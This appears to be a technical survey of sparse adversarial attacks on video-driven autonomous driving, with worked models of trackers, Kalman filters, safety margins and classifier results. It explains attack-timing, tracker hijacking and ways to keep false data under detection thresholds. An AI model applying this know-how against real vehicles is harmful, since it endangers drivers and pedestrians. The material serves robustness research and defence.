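# Adversarial attacks on a few frames of driving video

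## Driving from video and attacks on a few frames

Many self-driving cars navigate mainly by video. Cameras record a stream of still images, or frames, and software uses them to control the steering, throttle and braking. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input that makes the vehicle act wrongly. A sparse attack changes the input at only a few moments of a drive.

Suppose a car travelling at 8 metres a second is about to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction with no traffic light. An oncoming car is 40 metres from the junction and travelling at 15 metres a second, so it will arrive in about 2.7 seconds, and the turning car should brake to let it pass. At 20 frames a second, the turning car's cameras record about 53 frames in that time. An attacker alters ten of them, half a second of video, just as the software has to decide whether to brake, and the software fails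 to detect the oncoming car in those ten frames. The turning car keeps its speed, and by the next clean frame it has travelled another four metres without starting to brake.

On an empty road the same ten frames would probably do no harm. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) simulates this manoeuvre, an "unprotected left turn", and places its high-risk moments in the few seconds when the car crosses the junction. A critical moment is a time step at which a wrong output is much more likely to cause a crash or a traffic violation than at most other steps. For an attack to be practical, the attacker must also recognise such a moment as it comes and get altered frames into the system in time, which needs separate evidence. Separate evidence is also needed for the idea, often treated as part of the same claim, that the software's memory of the altered frames prolongs the error once the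 video is clean. In the example, the four metres could cause a crash even if the car had no memory.

### From camera to steering wheel

The older design is a modular pipeline, a chain of separately built programs whose stages are described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Perception software detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and velocities. Prediction software forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, planning software computes the car's own trajectory, and a controller converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. A single image shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving, so estimating velocity from video usually requires a tracker, a program that links detections of the same object across frames. In the left turn, the planner may work as intended and still send the car into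 the junction because the list of objects it received omitted the oncoming car.

An end-to-end system is a learned system whose training covers the whole path from sensor input to a trajectory or control commands. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that many such systems still contain recognisable steps for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction. They count as end-to-end because training optimises those steps for the final driving plan. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla moved to a single network from camera to actuation in 2024. Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser. Modular systems remain in production vehicles. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) gives the practical reasons that several suppliers build the parts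 and that safety processes assume requirements engineers can verify component by component.

An attack is easier to trace in a modular system, where a tester can inspect the list of detected objects and find the frame in which an oncoming car went missing. The parts of an end-to-end system exchange internal numerical features instead, and Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *AD²* that this makes it hard to trace how a corrupted image affects the controls.

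### What the software keeps from earlier frames

Temporal context is the information a system keeps from earlier frames to interpret the current one. Some planners keep no earlier images. DrivoR, which *Driving on Memory* (2026) builds on, encodes the camera images from a single moment and combines them with the car's motion status. An altered image can spoil DrivoR's output at that moment, but the next output starts from new images.

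Most designs keep some information from earlier frames, and the form of that information determines how long an altered frame can affect the output. A sliding window holds the latest *k* frames, or features that the network has computed from them, and drops the oldest as each new one arrives, so an altered frame is used in *k* successive outputs. A recurrent state is a running summary. At each step the network merges the new frame into the summary and keeps only the result. *Exploring Recurrent Long-term Temporal Fusion for Multi-view 3D Perception* (2023) describes the window as combining the present frame with the previous *k* − 1, and the recurrent state as combining it with the whole history. An altered frame therefore doesn't drop out of a recurrent state at any fixed step, and its influence may fade quickly or slowly, depending on what the network has learned.

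Multi-camera systems often store bird's-eye-view features, a grid that merges all the camera images into one representation of the surroundings as if seen from above. Because the car moves between frames, the software has to align the old grid with the new one before combining them. *OnlineBEV* (2025) describes keeping such features either in a fixed-length window or as a recurrent state, so a tester cannot tell from the term "bird's-eye-view memory" alone how long an altered frame will affect the system.

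For each object, a tracker stores a position, a speed and a count of frames since the last matching detection. Trackers commonly wait for several detections before they accept a new object, and keep an object for a while after detections stop. These rules can weaken an attack or make its effect last longer. If the oncoming car disappears from three frames, a tracker that keeps lost objects for five will continue to estimate its position from its last known speed, and the planner's input hardly changes. If the car disappears for ten frames, the tracker deletes it and may then need several clean frames before it lists the car again.

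Some planners also store their own earlier plans. The planner in *MomADv2* (2026) keeps a bank of planning states from the last four frames. It empties the bank at the start of a sequence and whenever a frame belongs to a new scene, has no valid predecessor or breaks the expected interval between frames. An altered frame that arrives on time would not trigger any of these resets. Stored plans can mislead a planner even without an attack. *Not All History Helps* (2026) singles out braking, stopping and restarting as situations where the speed trend in an earlier plan may no longer fit. A left turn across traffic can involve all three.

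Vision-language-action models, which build a driving system on a language model that accepts images, use a frame buffer. The software converts each image into tokens, the numerical units that a language model processes, and places the tokens of past and present images together in the model's input. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 takes the four latest images from each of four cameras, sampled ten times a second, plus 16 records of the car's position over the past 1.6 seconds. Altering all the cameras at one sampled moment therefore changes a quarter of the images the model receives. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a longer history easily exceeds the amount of input such models can take. *MindVLA-U1* (2026) instead passes a compact learned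 memory from frame to frame, so an altered frame can affect later driving with no fixed time limit, as it can in a model with a recurrent state.

The number of altered frames is hard to interpret without the sampling rate. In the tests of *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), Alpamayo 1.5 receives four frames at ten a second and another planner, SparseDrive, receives four at two a second, so an altered frame stays in Alpamayo's buffer for 0.4 seconds and in SparseDrive's for two seconds. But slow sampling also gives a system some protection, because altering only frames it never uses has no effect. Software that reads two frames a second from a camera recording 20 a second skips nine of every ten.

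### The general form of a sparse attack

A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to an input. For a single image *x*, the standard problem is to find the smallest change δ that alters the answer of a network *f*, so that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*). Researchers often limit the change per pixel to a maximum, ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 lets each value move by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range.

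Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, carried the problem over to software that acts step by step, in their case players of Atari games. In the notation that Fan and colleagues later used for driving, the attack is:

s′ₜ = sₜ + xₜδₜ, with xₜ = 0 or 1, |δₜ| ≤ ε, and Σ xₜ ≤ Γ

Here sₜ is the true input at time step *t*, and s′ₜ is what the victim, the system under attack, receives. The switch xₜ is 1 when the attacker alters the input and 0 otherwise. Γ is the attack budget, the largest number of steps the attacker may alter in one drive, and it should be much smaller than the total number of steps. Within these limits, the attacker chooses the values of xₜ and the perturbations δₜ that best serve a goal, such as causing a collision. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds a defensive training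 method on the same expression. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) adapts it to recorded video by adding δₜ to a set of selected frames and leaving the others unchanged.

Finding the best attack is hard even when the attacker can alter only a few steps. There are 4,526 ways to choose at most three steps to alter in a 30-step drive, and about 288 million in one minute of video at 20 frames a second. The attacker also can't score each step separately and add up the scores, because altering one step changes what the car does and therefore what the cameras record next. Lin and colleagues therefore split the problem into *when to attack* and *how to attack*, and most later work on timed attacks has kept the split.

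The switches xₜ determine when the attacker changes the input, and δₜ determines the change, which need not be faint noise. In *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026), the attacker replaces either the camera image or the numerical readings of the car's state with the version from *n* steps earlier. For the replaced input, this means δₜ = sₜ₋ₙ − sₜ. Every replayed image is genuine, and no ε limits the change, so its size depends on how far the scene has moved in *n* steps.

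The formula does not cover how an attack is delivered. Sahu and colleagues sort attacks into digital ones that alter image data, physical ones that modify or place objects in the scene, and physics-based ones that interfere with sensor hardware. The delivery method limits which frames can be attacked. An attacker who controls the data path between camera and computer can alter single frames, whereas an object at the roadside stays in view for many frames in a row.

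### How sparse is sparse

An attack schedule is the list of time steps at which the attacker alters the input. The usual schedules are every step, fixed intervals, random steps, a single burst, and steps chosen according to the situation. Sahu and colleagues compare attacks on every step, every 4th step and every 11th. At 20 frames a second, an attacker who alters every 11th frame changes about 1.8 frames a second (20 ÷ 11), or 9% of the video. The table applies the same arithmetic to one minute of driving.

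| Attack schedule | Altered frames in one minute | Share of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 1,200 | 100% |
| Every 4th frame | 300 | 25% |
| Every 11th frame | about 109 | 9% |
| One burst of half a second | 10 | 0.8% |
| Three frames chosen from the situation | 3 | 0.25% |

Random schedules can have any of these totals and serve mainly as a control. If attacking chosen steps causes no more crashes than attacking the same number of random steps, choosing when to attack has not made the attack more effective.

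The share of altered frames can understate how much of the system's input the attacker has touched. If the attacker alters every 11th frame and the system reads a sliding window of four consecutive frames, four of every 11 windows (36%) contain an altered frame. With a window of 11 frames or more, every window contains at least one.

How tight an attack budget is also depends on the length of the drive. Fan and colleagues train attackers with budgets of five to ten steps, but their simulated drives last at most 30 steps, so the attacker may alter 17% to 33% of a full-length drive. A budget of ten is a much tighter limit in a minute of video.

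### Carry-over in the model and in the world

Carry-over is the part of an attack's effect that remains after the input is clean again. It can remain in the model, as an altered frame still in the window, a disturbed recurrent state or a car that the tracker has deleted. It can also remain in the world, as a change in the vehicle's position and speed. The left turn involves both kinds, since the tracker is missing an entry and the vehicle has travelled four metres without braking.

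The distinction matters for repairs. Clearing the memory would remove the disturbed state, but it would also discard good history and would not move the car back. Braking early might make up for the lost distance but leave the tracker as wrong as before. Each problem can also contribute to the other. Alpamayo 1 receives a record of its own recent movement, so a swerve caused by an altered frame enters the model's input as true history and stays there for up to 1.6 seconds, even though every image is clean by then.

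### Open and closed loop

In an open-loop test, researchers run the system on recorded data, and its outputs do not change what it receives next. In the left turn, such a test could show that the planned trajectory shifts from "wait" to "go" and how many frames pass before it shifts back. It could not show a crash, because the car in the recording waits regardless of what the software outputs. Open-loop tests are therefore well suited to measuring carry-over in the model, which they isolate, but they cannot measure carry-over in the world.

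In a closed-loop test, each action the system takes changes its next input. The attack can then affect later driving through both the model's memory and the car's position, and a collision alone is not enough to tell which of them caused it. One way to separate them is to repeat the drive and clear the model's memory when the attack ends, while leaving the car where it is.

Guan and colleagues explain why open-loop and closed-loop tests often give different results for the same system. An open-loop test uses only situations that an expert driver reached, while a closed-loop test also includes situations that the software's own mistakes created. A safe trajectory may receive a lower open-loop score because it differs from the recorded one. Closed-loop scores depend on the controller, the simulated physics and chance. Benchmarks such as NAVSIM, which evaluates a planned trajectory on real recordings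 in which other road users do not react, fall between the two.

### Simulators and measures

Nearly all closed-loop attack research takes place in simulation because of cost and safety. CARLA is an open-source simulator that renders streets, traffic and weather and supplies the driving software with camera images and other sensor data. Sahu and colleagues run it at 20 steps a second and have the simulator wait for the software's output before computing the next step. This removes the delay that slow software would cause on a road. A slight change in control alters how surrounding traffic behaves, and the same settings may not reproduce the same drive, so a difference between two single runs is weak evidence.

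SUMO simulates traffic flow and does not need images. In Fan and colleagues' left-turn experiment, the driving software receives 26 numbers: the car's own speed and direction, and the distance, bearing, speed and direction of travel of each of the six nearest vehicles. The formula is the same, except that sₜ is a list of numbers instead of a frame. But Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter those numbers, and their experiment does not show whether any change to a video would produce the required errors in speed and distance.

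The simplest measure is the collision rate, the share of test drives that end in a collision. Studies also need to measure this rate without an attack, because simulated drivers sometimes crash anyway. CARLA studies often report a driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. Sahu and colleagues use factors of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route after hitting one vehicle and running one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. A car that stops after 42% of the route with no violations gets the same score, so studies should also report route completion and the combined penalty.

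Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success, and these definitions have little in common. Xiong and Chang count an attack as successful if a collision follows within a set number of steps. Bin Jahlan and colleagues count a success when, by their overlap measure, a model's description of a video shares less than half its wording with the description it gave before the attack. Under that definition, a harmless paraphrase could count as a success, and an attack that changed only "red" to "green" could count as a failure.

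## Mathematical models of how one bad frame lasts

After one altered frame, an error in the software's memory usually shrinks with each clean frame, but an error in the car's speed keeps moving the car to the wrong place until something corrects it. Small mathematical models can estimate both effects and show what else must be true for one altered frame to lead to a crash.

### Windows and recurrent states

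Suppose the software estimates the distance to an oncoming car by averaging the last four frames, and one of those frames is wrong by 2 metres. The estimate is off by 0.5 metres for four outputs in a row, then the bad frame leaves the window and the error drops to zero. A learned network combines frames in more complicated ways, but if its window is *K* frames long, the direct influence of one frame still ends after *K* steps.

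A bad frame can still affect a planner indirectly after it has left the image buffer. If the planner takes its own recent plans as input, a plan spoiled by the bad frame affects the next plan, which in turn affects the one after. Such a planner is a recurrent system even if its image buffer has a fixed length.

For a recurrent state, the simplest model multiplies the error by a constant *a* at each clean frame:

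e₍ₜ₊₁₎ = a eₜ

After *n* clean frames the error is *aⁿ* times its original size, so everything depends on *a*.

| Value of *a* | What happens to the error | Time at 20 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | halves in about 2 frames | 0.1 seconds |
| 0.9 | halves in about 7 frames | 0.3 seconds |
| 0.99 | halves in about 69 frames | 3.4 seconds |
| 1 | stays the same | no limit |
| 1.05 | doubles in about 14 frames | 0.7 seconds |

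A real network's state holds thousands of numbers, so *a* becomes a matrix, and an error can fade quickly in one direction and slowly in another. A linear filter allows an exact test of whether an error fades. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016) gives the matrix that multiplies the estimation error at each step, and the expected error goes to zero if that matrix is stable (all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude). A trained network has no single such matrix, because the effect of a disturbance depends on the scene and on what the state already contains. An error in a network usually can't grow forever, because most networks keep their internal values within a range. An error with *a* above 1 is more likely to level off, and it may leave the system in a different settled state, such as one that represents the junction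 as empty.

### A tracker with a gain of 0.3

Trackers are easier to analyse because their rules are explicit. Most of them use some form of Kalman filter, which repeats two steps that *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack* (2020) sets out as equations. The filter first predicts where the object should be now, and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

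new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

Here *K* is the gain, not the length of a window, and the difference in brackets is the innovation. The filter sets the gain according to the assumed measurement noise. A higher gain moves the estimate closer to the latest detection and further from the prediction.

If the filter has a gain of 0.3 and its prediction is exactly right, an altered frame that places the oncoming car 2 metres too far away shifts the estimate by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 metres. Each clean frame then removes 30% of the remaining error, leaving 0.42 metres after the first and 0.29 metres after the second. This is the same decay as in the recurrent model with *a* = 0.7. The error falls below 10 centimetres at the sixth clean frame, about a third of a second after the attack.

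Lowering the gain makes the error smaller but longer-lasting. With a gain of 0.1, the same false measurement shifts the estimate by only 0.2 metres, but the error takes seven clean frames to halve. Added up over all frames, the error is 2 metres whether the gain is 0.1 or 0.3. If the attacker repeats the false measurement, the errors build up, but they never exceed the 2-metre error in the measurement. With a gain of 0.3, three altered frames in a row produce errors of 0.6, 1.02 and 1.31 metres.

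A false position also changes the tracker's estimate of speed. Suppose each metre of innovation changes the estimated speed by 1 metre a second. The 2-metre error then adds a false speed of 2 metres a second. Clean detections that reach the track correct this too, and after three of them about 0.3 metres a second remains. If detections stop reaching the track, the false speed remains, and after one second the estimated position is wrong by 2.6 metres.

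### How tracking rules prolong an error

A detection reaches the track only if it passes a gate, a test of whether it lies close enough to the prediction. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses a common version, which divides the squared innovation by its expected variance and applies a limit that 99% of genuine measurements should meet. In one dimension, that limit is about 2.6 standard deviations. If the innovation has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the gate rejects anything more than 1.3 metres from the prediction, and the 2-metre false measurement does no more harm than a missing frame. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the limit is 2.6 metres and the gate accepts the false measurement.

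An attacker who can estimate the limit may keep each false measurement just inside it. In the 2021 tests, false lidar detections that stayed consistent over several frames passed the gate and formed their own tracks. Once an attack has pushed a track far enough from the real car, the gate rejects the true detections.

With the same numbers, suppose the gate is 1.3 metres and the attacker places each false detection 1.2 metres beyond the prediction. After two altered frames, the track's position is wrong by 0.78 metres and its speed by 2.4 metres a second. The next predicted position is wrong by 0.9 metres, so the true detection still falls inside the gate and the track recovers. If the attacker alters a third frame, the next prediction is wrong by 1.44 metres. The gate then rejects the true detection, and the error grows by 3.6 metres every second instead of fading. A full Kalman filter may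 recapture the car later, because its gate widens while it goes without measurements.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduces tracker hijacking, an attack that exploits this effect. The tracker matches detections to tracks by how much their boxes overlap. The attack erases the real car's box and adds a similar one, shifted as far as it can be while still matching the car's track. With settings taken from earlier work, at 30 frames a second, the tracker creates a track after 6 consecutive frames with a detection and deletes one after 60 frames without a match. An attacker who only hides the car therefore has to succeed for 60 frames, while hijacking needed two or three on average in the paper's tests on recorded video.

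Both rules prolong the damage after the video is clean again. The old track, which no longer matches a car, continues on its false course for up to two seconds. The real car is visible in every frame, but the tracker doesn't list it until it has been detected six times, which takes 0.2 seconds. A car turning at 8 metres a second travels 1.6 metres in that time. The old track can be the greater danger if its false course crosses the road ahead, because the car using the tracker may then brake hard unnecessarily with traffic behind it.

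### What one wrong command does to the car

In the left-turn simulation of Fan and colleagues, the car can accelerate or brake at up to 7.6 metres per second squared, and each step changes its speed by the acceleration multiplied by the length of the step. If one frame lasts 0.05 seconds, a wrong command at full strength changes the speed by 7.6 × 0.05 = 0.38 metres per second. By the end of the frame, the car is only a centimetre from where it should be. If nothing corrects the speed, the error grows to 0.76 metres after two seconds.

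A controller usually corrects the error. If it detects the extra 0.38 metres per second and slows the car at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, it removes that speed in 0.19 seconds, and the car ends up about 4 centimetres too far forward. Engines and brakes also take time to respond, so a real car would not reach full acceleration within one frame. However, the error doubles if the car accelerates when it should be braking at full strength.

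Steering errors build up differently because a wrong heading keeps moving the car sideways as it drives. In the standard equations of motion, the heading changes at a rate of *v* tan φ / *L*, where *v* is the speed, φ the steering angle and *L* the distance between the axles. At 15 metres a second, with 2.8 metres between the axles, a steering error of 2 degrees for one frame turns the car by about half a degree. Two seconds later, the car is 28 centimetres to one side of its original path.

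These figures depend on how long a simulation step lasts, which Fan and colleagues do not state. If a step lasted a full second, one attacked step could change the speed by 7.6 metres a second, 20 times as much as one attacked frame of video could. "Three attacks" in a simulation may therefore correspond to far more than three attacked frames.

### The last point at which braking works

The same displacement can be harmless or fatal depending on how much room the car has. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, define that room as the safety potential:

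δ = d_safe − d_stop

d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. In a straight line, d_stop is *v*² / (2*b*), where *b* is the deceleration. Jha and colleagues set *b* to the greatest comfortable deceleration, so a car can be unsafe by their definition and still avoid a crash by braking harder. If *b* is instead the car's maximum deceleration, δ reaches zero at the last point where braking can still prevent a collision.

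At 8 metres a second and 7.6 metres per second squared, the turning car needs 4.2 metres to stop. Its last braking point is therefore 4.2 metres before the oncoming car's path. An attack uses up the margin before that point in two ways, since the car covers ground while the attack lasts and may also leave it at a higher speed, with a longer stopping distance. If the car accelerates as hard as it could have braked, an attack of length τ uses up

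2vτ + bτ²

metres of margin. That is 0.82 metres for one frame and 9.9 metres for ten. If the car merely keeps its speed, the loss is *v*τ, which is 0.4 metres for one frame and 4 metres for ten.

A time step is critical for a given attack if δ is above zero when the attack starts and the attack brings it to zero or below. At 8 metres a second, the car crosses the last 0.82 metres of margin in about two frames, so a one-frame attack has a window of about a tenth of a second. A ten-frame attack has a window of more than a second. A slow computer or slow brakes would move the last braking point further back from the junction, but would not make these windows much wider.

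Once a turning car has passed its last braking point, the safest course may be to finish the turn quickly. The dangerous error is then detecting a false obstacle rather than missing a real one, because a false obstacle in a single frame could make the car brake in the oncoming lane. That decision is committed, meaning the car has no room left to reverse it even if the next frame is clean.

One altered frame therefore usually won't cause a crash unless the safety margin is already small, the car makes a decision it cannot reverse, or a wrong entry stays in the software's record of the scene after the attack ends. Otherwise, the error in memory fades within a few frames and the car corrects a displacement of centimetres.

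Fault-injection experiments, in which researchers deliberately corrupt parts of a driving system, are consistent with this. Jha and colleagues tested driving software from Nvidia and Baidu with a program that searched for faults likely to bring δ to zero. The program picked 561 of 98,400 possible faults, and 460 of those produced a hazard. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. Each scene was one camera frame, so under 1% of the frames were critical. In one case, another car cut in on a motorway and reduced δ from 20 metres to 2. A corrupted throttle command at that moment led to a crash.

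They also injected 5,000 faults at random and caused no hazards. They attribute this to the software recomputing its output 60 to 100 times a second, to filters and controllers that smooth out brief errors, and to the many scenes in which no fault would matter. The comparison with the search is not quite fair, because many of the random faults were probably milder. If all 5,000 had come from the list of 98,400, about 23 should have been hazardous. Random faults are also a poor model of an attacker. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, found that attacks timed to a chosen interval forced emergency braking 33 times as often as random attacks.

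The effect of an error depends on its kind as well as its timing. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) reports 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, just over half of them with errors in the information that perception passes to the planner. Missed objects, phantom objects and delayed information significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift in the perceived positions brought cars closer together but did not significantly increase collisions. The margin model predicts this result for small position errors, which use up only part of the margin. The study compares kinds of error but does not give the number of frames each would need to cause a collision.

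### Limits on how often and how long data may stop

Control theory offers a guarantee for a related attack, called denial of service, in which the attacker interrupts the data instead of altering it. De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, consider a machine whose sensors and controller communicate over a network. When the attacker blocks the network, the controller receives no measurements and the machine receives no new commands, so it keeps applying the last one. For a car, this would mean a frozen camera image and an unchanged throttle.

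They follow a single number *V* that measures how far the system is from its target. While data arrive, *V* shrinks at least at a rate ω₁. While they do not, it can grow at a rate of up to ω₂. If the network is blocked for a share *p* of the time, the shrinking wins when ω₁(1 − *p*) is greater than ω₂*p*, which is the same as

p < ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂)

The 2013 result limits only the total length of the interruptions, and its basic version assumes that a new command goes out the instant the network returns. Real equipment tries again at intervals, so every interruption costs its own length plus some waiting. Many short interruptions can then do as much damage as a few long ones. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, therefore limit frequency as well. In any period of length *t*, the attacker may start at most η + *t*/τ_D interruptions, with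 a total length of at most κ + *t*/T. The constants η and κ allow for occasional bursts. The system stays stable if

Δ*/τ_D + 1/T < ω₁ / (ω₁ + ω₂)

where Δ* is the longest wait between attempts to communicate during an interruption. The proof makes no assumption about the attacker's strategy or knowledge, so within these limits the attacker may choose the worst possible moments.

The guarantee can greatly understate how much interruption a system can tolerate. In the paper's numerical example, a system that is unstable without control, the guarantee covers interruptions for about 3% of the time. A different controller raises that to about 10%. In a simulated run with the second controller, the system stayed under control even though the network was blocked for about 42% of the time.

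The approach requires linear, known equations for the machine, sensors that measure its full state, and an existing controller that stabilises it. *On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2014) extends the approach to nonlinear systems. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (Feng and Tesi, 2016) presents controllers that predict the missing measurements and are meant to tolerate as much interruption as possible. A network that drives from camera images does not come with known equations, so nobody can simply calculate ω₁ and ω₂ for it.

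Stability is also a weaker property than safety. A stable system returns towards its target, or stays near it under continuing disturbances, but the car can still hit an obstacle on the way. Half a second of blocked video in a minute is 0.8% of the time, well within a 3% limit, and the guarantee permits a burst of that length. In the left turn, the car would travel four metres during that burst without a new command.

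### Why false data differ from missing data

De Persis and Tesi classify attacks that manipulate data separately, as deception attacks, which their results do not cover. Their model treats every measurement that arrives as true, so an altered frame that arrives on time would count as a successful update, even though the controller would then act on false information about the road.

A false measurement can shift the tracker's estimate much further than a missing frame does. If a frame is missing, the filter relies on its prediction. If the oncoming car brakes at 3 metres per second squared during that frame, the prediction is wrong by about 4 millimetres. The false measurement of 2 metres shifted the estimate by 60 centimetres, 160 times as far. The attacker also chooses the direction of a false measurement, and the software gets no sign of a fault unless the gate or another check catches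 it.

Such checks have limits even in theory. A standard detector raises an alarm when the innovations are larger than normal noise would explain. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes an attack that reverses the sign of each innovation. Noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so the reversed values have the same statistics as the true ones and the chance of an alarm does not change. But the filter corrects its estimate in the wrong direction at every step. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* cites conditions under which an attacker can increase the estimation error without limit while the innovations stay within normal bounds.

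By contrast, *Model-free False Data Injection Attack in Networked Control Systems* (2022) starts from a system that is already stable and shows that it remains stable if the false data are bounded. The two results do not conflict, because an unlimited error requires an attacker who keeps injecting data, which a few frames do not allow. Bounded false data can still be harmful. If every measured distance is 2 metres too long, the simple tracker remains stable but settles on an estimate that is wrong by 2 metres, about the width of a car.

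### A bound on the change in action

Xiong and Chang derive a limit for one kind of false data, their replay of an old camera image or old numerical readings. Let *m* be the replayed input and *k* the delay in steps. They assume that the driving policy π, the function that turns observations into actions, is Lipschitz with constant *L*. This means that changing the observation by some distance changes the action by at most *L* times that distance. It follows that

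|π(õₜ) − π(oₜ)| ≤ L × Δₘ(t, k)

where oₜ is the true observation, õₜ is the observation with the old input in it, and Δₘ(*t*, *k*) is the distance between input *m* now and *k* steps ago.

Suppose a car is slowing at 4 metres per second squared and an attacker replaces its speed reading with one from half a second earlier. The old reading is 2 metres per second too high. Let the policy's command run from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration, and let *L* be 0.1 for each metre per second. The command can then change by at most 0.2. Multiplying this by the 7.6 metres per second squared used above gives a change in acceleration of at most 1.5 metres per second squared, which changes the car's speed by at most 0.08 metres per second over one step of 0.05 seconds.

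The bound is an upper limit on the change in action and does not prove that any harm occurs. It is informative when it is small. If an input has not changed in *k* steps, for example, replaying it has no effect, so a stale image of an unchanging scene is harmless. A large bound is not very informative, because the policy may ignore the part of the image that changed. The bound will often be large for networks that take images as input, because *L* has to cover the most sensitive case, and two successive views from a moving car can differ in nearly every pixel while calling for the same action. Xiong and Chang assume that *L* exists and do not measure it for the policies they attack.

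They also prove that the mixture of old and new inputs must differ statistically from normal observations by at least as much as the replayed input does. This lower limit applies only to the observations, so a policy could receive a very unusual mixture and still act correctly.

To compare the two inputs, they approximate the change in action as the policy's local sensitivity to an input multiplied by the change in that input. They conclude that if both inputs have changed about equally, an attacker does more by replaying the one to which the policy is more sensitive. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the mathematics does not quite establish it. The approximation holds only for small changes, and a delay of many steps may produce a large one. The method also compares upper limits on the two effects, and the input with the higher limit can have the smaller effect if it changed in a direction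 the policy ignores. Their simulator experiments, in which the same attack caused many more crashes with some policies than with others, are better evidence of harm than these limits.

The bound covers a single action. If the policy has a recurrent state, the replayed observation also enters its memory and can alter later actions. Bounding that effect would require an estimate of how fast the disturbance fades, which is *a* in the simple model.

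## Recorded-video tests of classifiers, detectors and trackers

Tests on recorded video can measure how fast an error fades in a trained network, which nobody can calculate in advance. Researchers alter only chosen frames and compare the network's outputs with those for the clean recording. Early tests used video classifiers, networks that assign a single label, such as "playing basketball", to a short clip.

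### Video classifiers

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, attacked classifiers for UCF101, a collection of 13,320 videos of 101 activities. Each clip had 40 frames. An image network converted every frame into features, and a recurrent network combined the features over time. The attack was white-box, which means that the attacker knows the network's internal weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. For a clip X, it looks for the perturbation E that minimises

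λ‖M · E‖₂,₁ − ℓ(X + M · E)

Here ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the perturbation small. M is a mask that equals 1 for frames the attacker may alter and 0 for the others, like the switch xₜ in the general formula. Wei, Zhu and Su set the mask in advance, with the altered frames at the start of the clip, so the attack did not select which frames to alter.

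The expression with the double bars is a penalty that adds up the size of the change in each frame. Suppose one attack makes a change of size 1 in each of four frames and another makes a change of size 2 in a single frame. The ordinary Euclidean norm over the whole clip is 2 for both attacks, but the penalty is 4 for the first and 2 for the second. The search therefore tends to concentrate the perturbation in a few frames.

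| Altered frames out of 40 | Clips with a wrong label | Average change per pixel, on the paper's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Attacks on fewer frames needed stronger changes. The average change was 28 times as large with one altered frame as with 40, but Wei, Zhu and Su judged even the larger change invisible to people.

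The recurrent network also produces a label at each frame, which shows how long the error lasts. In four example clips with eight altered frames at the start, the labels mostly stayed wrong through the clean frames that followed. In one clip, the error lasted for 28 clean frames before the labels became correct for the last four.

A changed label for a whole clip is weaker evidence of carry-over, because altered frames can change the label even if the classifier has no memory. One classifier in the study had no memory and averaged the features of all frames. With 20 of the 40 frames altered, the attack still fooled it on 87.3% of clips. The attack fooled a basic recurrent network on 95.2%, and LSTM and GRU, two recurrent designs that retain information for longer, on 100%. Wei, Zhu and Su point out that the success rate was higher for networks with longer memory.

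They also calculated a single perturbation from training videos and added it to videos not used in the calculation. It fooled the classifier on 95.2% of them. This matters for live attacks because an attacker on the road cannot calculate a perturbation for a frame the camera has not yet recorded.

Later work let the attack choose its frames. Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, altered one frame in 40 by adding noise and slightly warping the image. Their search tries one frame, calculates the best perturbation for it and uses the result to decide which frame to try next. They also ran the 2018 method for comparison. These are the shares of UCF101 clips on which each attack produced a wrong label:

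| Classifier | 2018 method, first frame | Noise and warping, first frame | Noise and warping, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 52.8% | 56.2% | 57.2% |
| I3D | 10.1% | 47.6% | 99.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 42.3% | 68.9% | 70.4% |

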